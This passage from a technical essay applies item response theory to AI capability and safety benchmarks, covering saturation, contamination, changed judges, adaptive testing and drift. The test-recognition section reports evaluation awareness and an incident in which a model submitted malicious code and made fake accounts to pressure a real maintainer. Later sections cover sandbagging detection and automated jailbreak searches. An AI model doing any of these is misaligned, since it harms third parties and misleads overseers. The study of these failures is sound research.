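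Capability could also explain part of what *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* calls truthfulness, since TruthfulQA scores followed capability closely in 2024. The paper included no capability benchmarks, so its factor analysis cannot separate truthfulness from capability.

### Why a saturated capability test makes safety look independent

The strength of a correlation depends on how much the models differ. Ren and colleagues included models from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which is tiny, to Mixtral 8x22B, which was among the strongest open models of its time. Almost any score that improves with size would correlate with capability across such a range. If the correlation is r in a varied group, and a narrower group has only u times the spread in capability, the correlation in the narrower group is

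r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the spread in capability halves, and to 0.32 when it falls to a quarter. A study of ten similar frontier models may therefore show a weak correlation on the same benchmark that showed a strong one across 26 varied models.

Saturation weakens the correlation further, as capping the scores did in the growth simulation. The size of this effect depends on the test's information, I, and on σ, the standard deviation of θ among the models. The observed correlation is roughly

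r × √(Iσ² / (1 + Iσ²))

Suppose capability and safety correlate at 0.8 within a group of models, σ is 0.5, and the safety scores contain no random error. The capability test has 500 items with a = 1 and b = 0.

| Average capability θ | Average capability score | Information | Observed correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 125 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 98% | 8.8 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.2 | 0.39 |

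In the bottom row, the safety benchmark follows capability exactly as closely as in the top row, but the observed correlation is below 0.40, which Ren and colleagues treat as low. Someone using their method with a saturated capability test could conclude that the benchmark measures something separate from capability. This could easily happen with today's models, because the 2024 capability score relied on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, which no longer separate the best models. A saturated safety test weakens the correlation in the same way.

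Researchers sometimes adjust a safety score for capability by removing the part that a capability test predicts. If the capability test is saturated, it predicts too little, so some of the effect of capability stays in the adjusted score. Two safety tests that both depend on capability will then still correlate, which can be mistaken for evidence of a separate safety trait. Wang, Han and colleagues found an adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks. This is probably mainly because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but other capabilities may also contribute, since the adjustment covered only the kind of knowledge that MMLU and GPQA measure.

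A harder capability test would avoid both mistakes. If none exists, researchers can at least estimate how much information the existing test provides about the models in the sample, and treat a low correlation as inconclusive if the test provides very little.

### Abilities and propensities

Standard item response theory assumes that more of the trait is always better. This assumption is reasonable for mathematics, since improving a model's mathematical ability should not make it fail an easier problem, but not for refusal, because a model can refuse too little or too much.

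In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) explain the difference by distinguishing capabilities from propensities. Both are dispositions, meaning what a system would do under certain conditions. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A capability shows in how a system's success changes as a task becomes more demanding, such as when a calculation uses longer numbers. A propensity shows in how its behaviour changes with incentives, such as a user who would be disappointed by a refusal or a sign that nobody is watching.

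Ren and colleagues had noticed a similar division in their results. As capability increased, scores rose on ETHICS, which tests whether models know what is right, but fell on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure how models tend to act. They warn against assuming that this pattern holds for other benchmarks without checking.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replaced the rising curve with a hill. Each item has a lower limit, l, and an upper limit, u, and a model is likely to succeed if its propensity lies between them:

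P = A / [(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))]

The first factor in the denominator penalizes having too little of the propensity, and the second penalizes having too much. The constant A sets the curve's peak to 100%, and the formula uses a larger a for narrow bands to keep the chance of success close to 50% at each limit. If u is infinite, there is no penalty for too much of the propensity, and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter curve.

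One of the paper's examples measures risk aversion. A model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second choice is best for maximizing the expected payment. On a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk, the limits are −3 and 1. With the paper's formula and a starting slope of 1, a model at −1 is certain to succeed, while models at 0, 1 and 3 succeed 90%, 54% and 4% of the time. A rising curve fitted to the same item would imply that either the reckless model or the timid one is the most able.

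To test the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told 12 models to adopt each of seven levels of a propensity, from −3 to +3. The propensities were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. In most cases, the estimated levels had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed levels. This shows that the method can detect a large change in behaviour when a prompt asks for it directly, but it is weaker evidence that the method can measure the subtler tendencies that models acquire in training.

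The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict which items a model will pass. They measured the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 50% for guessing. Across six existing benchmarks, adding propensities to a predictor based on capability demands raised this probability by 1.9 percentage points when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark. The gain was 0.15 points when it had, which could be due to chance. Small gains are expected because most questions on ordinary benchmarks depend little on propensities.

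The method also addresses an objection that Voudouris and colleagues make to most uses of item response theory in AI. The same responses usually determine both difficulty and θ, so the estimates are circular, and a model's θ can change only because someone adds other models to the sample. They recommend measuring the relevant features of each item before any model takes the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do this by having a language model read each item and assign its limits according to a written guide.

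Those ratings are still rough. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities. One language model wrote 8,376 items, each with an intended lower and upper limit on the scale from −3 to +3, and another model rated the items without seeing those limits. Its ratings matched the intended limits exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. An error of one level is as large as the step between neighbouring instructions in the earlier experiment. Random errors would partly cancel out over many items, but a rater that always set the upper limit one level too high would make excessive caution look acceptable.

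Propensity tests can saturate too. A model may never do something dangerous under any incentive that researchers can ethically test. This shows only that the incentive needed is stronger than those they tried, just as a perfect exam score gives only a lower limit on ability. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the same incentives in harmless tasks and extrapolating to dangerous ones, but they acknowledge that finding harmless tasks with the right structure is the main scientific difficulty.

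If strictness is a propensity, it should not keep rising indefinitely. Harmful requests set a lower limit on how strict a model should be, and harmless ones set an upper limit. Once a model is between the two, its strictness should stay flat, and a further rise would be a failure. Subtracting strictness from capability therefore makes little sense, even if someone finds a common unit for them. Distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones is more like an ability. In the threshold example, it corresponds to the distance between the averages for the two kinds of request. That distance can keep growing as long as testers can write harder cases.

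## Do test items measure the same thing in later models?

Scores from different generations are comparable only if each item relates to the trait in the same way in every generation. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. In symbols, the chance of passing may depend on θ but not also on the generation:

P(pass | θ, generation) = P(pass | θ)

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when two test-takers with the same θ have different chances of passing it. For instance, a question about the parts of a sailing boat is easier for children who live on the coast than for inland children with equally good vocabularies. A difference in average scores does not establish DIF, because one group may have a higher θ.

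The capability indices and safety studies described so far give each item or benchmark a single difficulty for all models. If an item becomes easier for later models for a reason other than growth in the trait being measured, the calculation still counts the change as growth.

### How a changed item passes for a better model

Suppose a test has two items, both with a = 1 and b = 0. An older model and its successor are both at θ = 0, but the successor's training data included the second item and its answer. This lowers the item's difficulty for the successor from b = 0 to b = −3.

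| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Newer model | 50% | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |

An analyst who assumes that neither item has changed credits the newer model with a gain of almost one unit of θ, as much as capability rose per generation in the five-generation example.

The scores alone don't show which item changed. Because P depends only on θ − b, the percentages would be the same if the model had gained three units and item 1 had become three units harder. If both items had become easier by the same amount, the results would look like a gain in θ, so causes that affect every item at once are the hardest to detect.

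Linking spreads the error further. Suppose 20 shared items connect an old test to a new one, and the newer models are one unit more capable. The shared items should look one unit easier for them. If four of the items have leaked and look four units easier, the average is 1.6, so the analyst places the newer models 0.6 units too high. New items whose difficulty is estimated from those models' results are then placed too high as well, and so are later models scored on those items, even if they never saw a leaked item. One such error looks like a sudden jump in capability. If it recurs at each of four links, four units of growth become 6.4, and progress seems 60% faster than it was.

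Models tested on both benchmarks can cause the same error. If they have seen the answers to the old benchmark but not the new one, the new benchmark looks harder than it is, and later models that do well on it look more capable than they are.

### Leaked answers and rehearsed refusals

The web text used to train models can include published test items and their answers, a problem called contamination. Models trained before a benchmark's release can't have seen its items, but later models may have, so contamination makes capability appear to improve faster than it did. Cheating has the same effect if later models find more shortcuts and testers miss them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

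Safety prompts can leak in a similar way. Anyone can download AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and train a model to refuse them. The model becomes safer on those requests but may still comply when someone words them differently, so training on known prompts makes the safety trend look steeper than it is. If contamination also inflates capability scores, the measured gap between the two could move in either direction.

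### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. If later models recognize tests more often, safety scores rise even if behaviour outside tests stays the same. A model that hides its abilities when it recognizes a capability test would make the capability trend look too flat.

AISI encountered this problem after an incident in July 2026. In a cybersecurity test, it had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting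 it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated tools, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 clarifications, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, to the model's summary of its work so far. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with all 16 clarifications. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. From reading the transcripts, the researchers think this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected that it was being tested on its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended and respects its limits.

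They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated challenges, and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
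| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 clearly attacked less in these simulations. They also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. Their results also don't establish that recognizing the test caused the drop, since both changes appeared in the same new models.

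Test recognition alone could lower a model's attack rate to 1% only if the model recognized the test in more than 98% of runs, assuming it never attacked in those runs and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. If a model with a 1% attack rate recognized the test less often than that, it would point to some real improvement. But models can recognize a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it identified the purpose as alignment testing 45% of the time, although the question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

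The newer Claude models mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 mostly cited obstacles. This difference in stated reasons is modest evidence of a real change, but a model that was behaving well because it was being tested might give the same reasons. The results also can't be used to rank the three newest Claude models, which made about five, one and zero attempts.

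Among the OpenAI models, attacks rose from 0% to 7% to 32%, but the test may exaggerate this decline in safety. Practical barriers were the main reason GPT-5.5 didn't attack, so its 0% partly reflects a lack of skill. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. If it would be more careful with real people, its 32% is too high. The same challenges could therefore overstate both Anthropic's gain in safety and OpenAI's decline.

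That is a weak defence of GPT-6 Astra, however, because the attacks violated its instructions even within a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also called a real maintainer a "persona". Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

Models have continued to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour.

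The bias depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognizes a test, as well as on how often it does so. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 10% of the runs it believes are real and 2% of the runs it recognizes as tests. If recognition rises from 32% to 43% and nothing else about the model changes, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour falls from 7.4% to 6.6%. The fall would be larger if the two rates were further apart.

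### Changed judges

Switching to a stricter automatic judge between model generations makes the safety trend look too flat, and switching to a more lenient one makes it look too steep. The same applies to graders on capability tests.

Suppose 4% of responses are unsafe in both model generations. The old judge detects half of these and the new one detects 90%, and neither flags safe responses. The safety score then falls from 98% to 96.4%. Because these scores are near the ceiling, the 1.6-point drop corresponds to a decrease of about 0.6 units of θ on items with a = 1.

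Even with the same judge, a test may not measure the same thing in later models. AdvBench's judge matches fixed strings of text, so it could miss a newer model's refusal if the wording is unfamiliar, which would hide an improvement in safety. Järviniemi and colleagues kept the judge constant by using Opus 5 to classify every model's runs, but Opus 5 was also one of the models tested.

Marks can also vary when no one has deliberately changed anything. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* repeatedly collected responses from the same endpoints, the online services through which users query models. A typical endpoint received different marks on 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer, where the judge is a trained classifier, and on 25% in TruthfulQA, where the judge measures similarity to reference answers. Many of these changes cancel out in the total score, but they make it hard to tell whether a particular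 item has changed.

One endpoint's scores changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items over two months, while ordinary variation would explain changes on only 2.0%. The model's behaviour had changed under the same name, so even a single point on a trend line may combine two versions of a model.

### Larger token budgets

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and testers usually limit how many an agent can use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, tested models with a range of token limits. The number of tokens a task needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so low limits cut off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

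Newer models gained more from large token budgets. AISI estimated each model's time horizon on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A small fixed budget therefore makes the measured capability trend too flat, much as a score ceiling does.

Raising the token budget partway through a series makes progress look faster than it is. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, without any change in the models. That is 2.8 doublings, which would look like more than a year of progress at AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months.

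Budgets matter less on tasks where extra effort doesn't help, such as those in HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. METR (2026) suggests that the raw score is fine in such cases, but that a metric must account for the budget if increasing it keeps raising the score. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that even 20 runs cut off at a million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. However, new models can also do new tasks that are hard to predict from such data, so the short runs do not show how far apart the generations are.

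A small budget can also inflate a safety score, because an agent that runs out of tokens before doing harm counts as safe. In the AISI challenges, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of 200 runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attacked more often in longer runs. A small budget can therefore understate an agent's capability while overstating its safety, which makes the gap between the two look too small.

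### Statistical tests for changed items

A common test for DIF fits this equation to each item:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃θg

Here g is 0 for older models and 1 for newer ones. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the item works the same way for both generations. If only β₂ differs from zero, the item has become easier or harder by the same amount at every θ. If β₃ differs from zero, its discrimination has changed.

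The number of models needed to detect a change in an item depends on the size of the change and on how many items the analyst tests. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting a change in one item, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. They assume that the models are independent and all have the same known θ.

| Change in difficulty | Pass rates in the two generations | Models per generation to test one item | Models per generation to test 500 items |
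|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% and 73% | 66 | 188 |
| 3 units | 50% and 95% | 12 | 33 |

Real studies would need more models than this. Many models share a developer and training data, and the newest may all have a higher θ than any older model, leaving no old and new models of equal ability to compare. The analyst must also estimate θ from items that have not changed. If most items have leaked, the test may instead flag the ones that have not.

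It is more practical to test a group of items that are suspect for a specific reason, such as having been published before the newer model was trained. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, and these reversals are also worth checking. If performance depended on a single trait that improved with each model, the reversals would be due to chance. Reversals that recurred on the same tasks across several developers' models would suggest that those tasks measure something else as well.

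### Person-fit statistics

Person-fit statistics look for an unlikely pattern of passes and failures in a single model. Take an easy item with b = −2, a hard one with b = 2, and a model at θ = 0. With a = 1, the chance that the model passes only the easy item is 78%, while the chance that it passes only the hard one is 1.4%. Both patterns give a score of one out of two. A widely used statistic, l_z, extends this comparison to the whole test:

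l_z = (ℓ − E(ℓ)) / √Var(ℓ)

ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the model's actual responses, given its estimated θ. E(ℓ) and Var(ℓ) are the mean and variance expected if the model's behaviour follows the fitted curves. A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern is improbable.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tried this on sandbagging, which here means changing behaviour to influence a test result. The researchers gave models 196 HarmBench items, with an instruction saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the cutoff for flagging sandbagging so that it would also flag 10% of ordinary models.

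Person-fit caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those that used a trigger, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout. A uniformly cautious model mostly looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. Comparing θ with the same model's past value caught 84% of these uniformly cautious runs, and using both checks caught 94–97% of each kind of run.

The comparison with past values cannot be used for a new generation, because a new model has no past value. Its θ may be higher than its predecessor's because it is safer or because it is more cautious in every test, and person-fit usually misses the second case. The experiment also covered only models prompted to change their behaviour, which, according to the paper, may be easier to catch than models that have learned to scheme.

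Person-fit can assess one new model at a time, but researchers first need many other models to estimate the item parameters and set the cutoff. This study set the cutoff using 171 models, about 17 of which fell below it. With 20 models, the cutoff would depend on about two. If five models in 100 sandbagged selectively, the test would probably catch all or nearly all of them but also flag nine or ten honest models, so a flag is only a reason to investigate.

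### Fresh items and re-scored responses

Fresh parallel items are written to match the old ones in content and difficulty. Suppose an older model refuses 80% of both the published prompts and a fresh set, while its successor refuses 98% of the published prompts and 88% of the fresh ones. With a = 1, the gain is 2.5 units of θ on the published set but only 0.6 on the fresh set, so about three-quarters of the apparent improvement is specific to the published prompts.

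This check needs only one model from each generation if there are enough items. With 250 items in each set, the successor's ten-point difference is more than four times its standard error. The older model must be tested on both sets, because its equal scores are the evidence that the sets are equally hard. It must not have trained on either set.

Testers can find the effect of a changed judge by re-scoring the older model's saved responses with the new judge, so that one judge has marked both generations. This also takes only one model per generation, and people can mark a sample of the responses to find out which judge is more accurate. Testers can re-score a saved run for a smaller token budget, but not for a larger one. A run of 50 million tokens shows whether the agent had succeeded by 2.5 million, but a run that stopped at 2.5 million doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded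 later.

Neither method removes the effect of recognition, since a model can recognize a fresh test as easily as an old one. Testers would need to vary the cues that reveal a test while keeping the task the same, and see how much the model's behaviour changes. One model per generation is enough for this as well, but it takes many runs. Detecting a difference between unsafe rates of 10% and 2% with 80% probability would take about 135 runs under each condition. The runs without those cues would also have to be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognize them as tests.

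## Can adaptive item pools prevent saturation?

Testers can replace questions that have leaked or become too easy with new ones. They could keep a large item pool, or stock of test questions, and add harder questions as models improve. An adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the model's earlier responses, could then give every model questions near its level. The test would have no fixed ceiling as long as testers could keep finding hard questions and measuring their difficulty.

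### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of θ. A program picks the unused item that is most informative at the current estimate, gives it to the model, marks the response, updates the estimate, and then repeats these steps. In the example below, every item has a = 1, the pool has items of every difficulty, and the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

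| Round | Difficulty of the chosen item | Response | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Pass | 1.8 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.8 | Fail | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Pass | 1.7 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.7 | Fail | 1.3 | 0.85 |

An adaptive test gives a harder item after a pass and an easier one after a failure. Each new response changes the ability estimate less, because the estimate already draws on more responses.

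The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of items. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tried tests of 50 to 500 medical questions. Testers can also stop once the standard error falls below a target, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) did in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. With a target of 0.1, their tests used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

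The resulting estimates differed from those based on the whole pool by 0.157 on average. If the true standard error were 0.1, the average difference would be about 0.08. One likely reason is that the standard error is calculated as if the difficulty and discrimination of every item were exactly known. The short and full tests also used different formulas to estimate θ. A test that stops at a standard error of 0.1 may therefore be only half as precise as it appears.

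### How much shorter can a test be?

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues introduced Fluid Benchmarking, the best-known adaptive method for language models, in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They estimated item parameters from 102 models, then tested saved versions of six other models from different stages of training. To check the scores, they used each one to predict the model's rank on a related benchmark. The predictions were off by an average of 20.0 places with ten random items and ordinary accuracy, compared with 10.1 places with ten adaptive items.

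With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3 places. Random items scored with item response theory gave 8.4, so choosing the items adaptively made almost no difference to the predictions. Adaptive selection still made the results steadier from one saved version to the next. It also picked fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in an adaptive set of 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 in a random set. Faulty items usually distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker models, so the program rarely picks them.

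Spagliardi and colleagues applied the same method to their six safety benchmarks. They looked for the fewest adaptive items whose ranking of ten held-out models had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with adaptive items | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
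| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.82 (at 3,000) | 0.97 (at 3,000) |

On AIR-Bench, random selection matched adaptive selection at about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items, so adaptive selection soon uses them up. Adaptive selection performed badly on SafetyBench, perhaps because only 19 models were left for estimating the parameters of more than 11,000 items.

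*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also found that adaptive selection helps most when the test is short. About ten adaptive items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. At 25 items the advantage was 4–21%, and by 50 items random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A random sample is representative of the whole benchmark, so its score estimates the full score directly. With an adaptive sample, the full score has to be predicted from θ, and errors in the item parameters don't shrink as the test gets longer.

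The most ambitious attempts to shorten testing use a few items to predict results on entirely different tests. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected 65 models' responses to 109,564 items (the WILD dataset). They assumed three abilities, one of which affects every item. They could predict a new model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to 16 adaptively chosen items, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 128 items, the error was still between 5 and 6 points.

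Items also differ in how many tokens they take to run. One kind of table puzzle took 60 times as many as a question about world religions. When the program chose items by information per token, it needed 22,000 tokens to reach the 7-point error instead of 141,000.

An error of 7 points is small across models that range from tiny to very large, but it would hide the difference between two frontier models at 92% and 98%. The researchers also left reasoning models out of the main study and only ran a small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the tasks were short.

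### Running out of difficult items

These studies mostly show that a short test can reproduce the results of a long one. A short test that perfectly reproduced a saturated benchmark would be saturated too. The pool can measure stronger models only if it includes items that those models sometimes fail.

Suppose testers want a standard error of 0.5 and all the items have a = 1. If the items match the model's level, each gives 0.25 units of information, and 16 are enough. If they all lie four units below the model's level, each gives only 0.018 units of information, and the testers need about 227. The model would fail about four of those 227, so the estimate would depend on four responses. Choosing items adaptively wouldn't help, because no item in the pool is more informative than the others.

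More discriminating items make the contrast larger. With a discrimination of a = 2, the testers would need either four items matched to the model's ability or nearly 3,000 items four units below it.

Hofmann and colleagues found that their method delayed saturation. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stopped improving, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptive items kept rising. The adaptive test could detect this progress because HellaSwag already contained hard enough items. Accuracy on random items averaged these with many that were easy for the model.

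Testers know least about the hardest items in a pool. If none of the models used for calibration can pass an item, their responses set only a lower limit on its difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such items effectively get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches these items, and testers can't tell which are slightly too hard for older models and which are far too hard. Krumdick and colleagues leave out items that all calibration models passed or all failed, and predict that a new model will get the same result on them. This prediction works well for an average model but is most likely to be wrong for a model that sets a record.

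The evidence on later models is limited but consistent with this concern. Li and colleagues calibrated a science test called ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in θ was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The increase is modest, but most of those models came from a public leaderboard of open models, and few were probably far more capable than the earlier ones.

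### Adding new items

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, rotating hidden subsets of items and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark. Refreshing alone may not be enough, though, since LiveBench is refreshed and still has a high saturation index.

In some dynamic benchmarks, people try to write items that the current model fails. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) ran this process for 20 rounds, with 550 new items per round. The writers' success rate stayed roughly constant against a fixed model but fell when the researchers updated the model between rounds. If a success rate fell from one in three attempts to one in thirty, for example, each hard item would take ten times as many attempts.

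*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies what happens when developers train on the latest model's failures before collecting the next round. It proves that the models improve at first but can stop improving after only three rounds. A more complicated design, in which some rounds combine the results of several others, guarantees more progress. The theorem shows that repeatedly collecting the latest model's failures may not produce a steady supply of useful new material, but it is about training, so it doesn't show that a pool of test items will run out.

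Selecting items this way also exaggerates later progress. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 1,000 questions, and testers keep only the roughly 500 that it fails. Its recorded score on the new test is zero, but if it took the test again it would score about 50%. An equally capable successor would also score about 50% and appear much more capable. Testers can avoid this error by running the old model again on the selected items and using only the second result.

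Testers also have to estimate the difficulty of every new item. If 20 models of known ability are all at the item's level, testers can estimate its difficulty from their responses with a standard error of about 0.45 (with a = 1). If the item is four units too hard for all of them, there is a 70% chance that every model fails, in which case the difficulty has no finite estimate. Adding more models of the same ability helps slowly. Testers may have to wait for stronger models to get a good estimate, as with the newest benchmarks in a capability index.

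*Knowing When to Stop* observes that a calibrated pool may not exist at all for new benchmarks or safety-critical tasks.

### How the Duolingo English Test does it

Educational testers can start using new items before many people have taken them. Duolingo predicts the difficulty and discrimination of each Duolingo English Test item from its content, then corrects the prediction as responses arrive. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo could update the item pool without re-analysing all its past data.

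They calibrate each quarter separately and use anchor items, which appear in both quarters, to put its results on the scale of a reference quarter. They first remove anchors with unstable estimates. Then they fit a provisional link, drop the worst-fitting 10% of anchors, and refit, up to five times. They compute the final link 200 times, each with a different plausible set of item parameters, so the item estimates include the link's uncertainty.

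Over four quarters, the difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. This is good evidence that the shortcut works as well as the full analysis. Both could still drift, because a change that affected most of the anchors in the same way would affect both analyses.

AI testers could copy much of this procedure, but they have far less data. Each quarter of the Duolingo study included hundreds of thousands of test-takers, while an AI benchmark may have a few dozen models. The abilities of English test-takers also probably change little between quarters. AI models keep improving, so the items used to link one generation to the next will eventually be too easy for that purpose.

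### Shared items and drift

Testers need to reuse items to link successive pools, but each use gives an item another chance to leak. When they test a closed model through its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions. Adaptive tests can increase the risk of leaks because they use the same few hard items for all the strongest models.

Li and colleagues limited the problem by choosing at random among the five most informative items instead of always using the most informative one. On average, two of their tests shared 11–23% of their items. But the models they tested varied widely in ability, so tests given to a group of frontier models would probably share more.

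Sharing fewer items between pools reduces their exposure but makes each link between pools less certain. Suppose the apparent change in an item's difficulty between two pools has a standard deviation of 0.5 units around the true shift. The link's standard error is then 0.1 with 25 shared items and 0.25 with four. Random errors partly cancel over successive links, so ten links with a standard error of 0.1 give a total error of about 0.32. Leaked items can cause a bias in the same direction at every link, and a bias of 0.1 per link would add up to 1 unit over ten links.

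AI testers can rerun an old model if its developer keeps it available, whereas schools can't retest students as they were ten years ago. Testers can therefore give new items to several earlier generations of models and link each new pool to all of them instead of only the previous one, which avoids a long chain of links. This works only while the older models still pass some of the new items, so two generations that are very far apart will still need others in between.

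### Safety prompts that are hard for only one model

Safety testers often build a pool by searching for prompts that make a particular model behave unsafely. These prompts are difficult for that model by construction but may be easy for every other model. If so, they violate measurement invariance, and using them as shared items distorts the scale.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful responses from each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The share of prompts that worked on the generation they targeted ranged from 12.3% for Gemma 4 to 33.7% for Gemma 3. Only 1.4–7.9% worked on the other generations, so the measured failure rate depended heavily on which generation the search had targeted.

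| Source of the prompts | Harmful responses from Gemma 3 | Harmful responses from Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Search against Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 2.4% |
| Search against Gemma 4 | 4.5–6.7% | 12.3% |
| Search against Gemma 1 or 2 | 4.5–6.7% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Standard prompts, without a search | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 4 looks about three units of θ safer than Gemma 3 (if a = 1) on prompts found by attacking Gemma 3, but about one unit less safe on prompts found by attacking Gemma 4. It looks one unit safer on the standard prompts and 0.5 to 1.6 units safer on prompts found by attacking the two older generations. If testers collect prompts by attacking each year's best model and reuse them the next year, every new model will seem much safer than its predecessor, even if a new search would find just as many failures.

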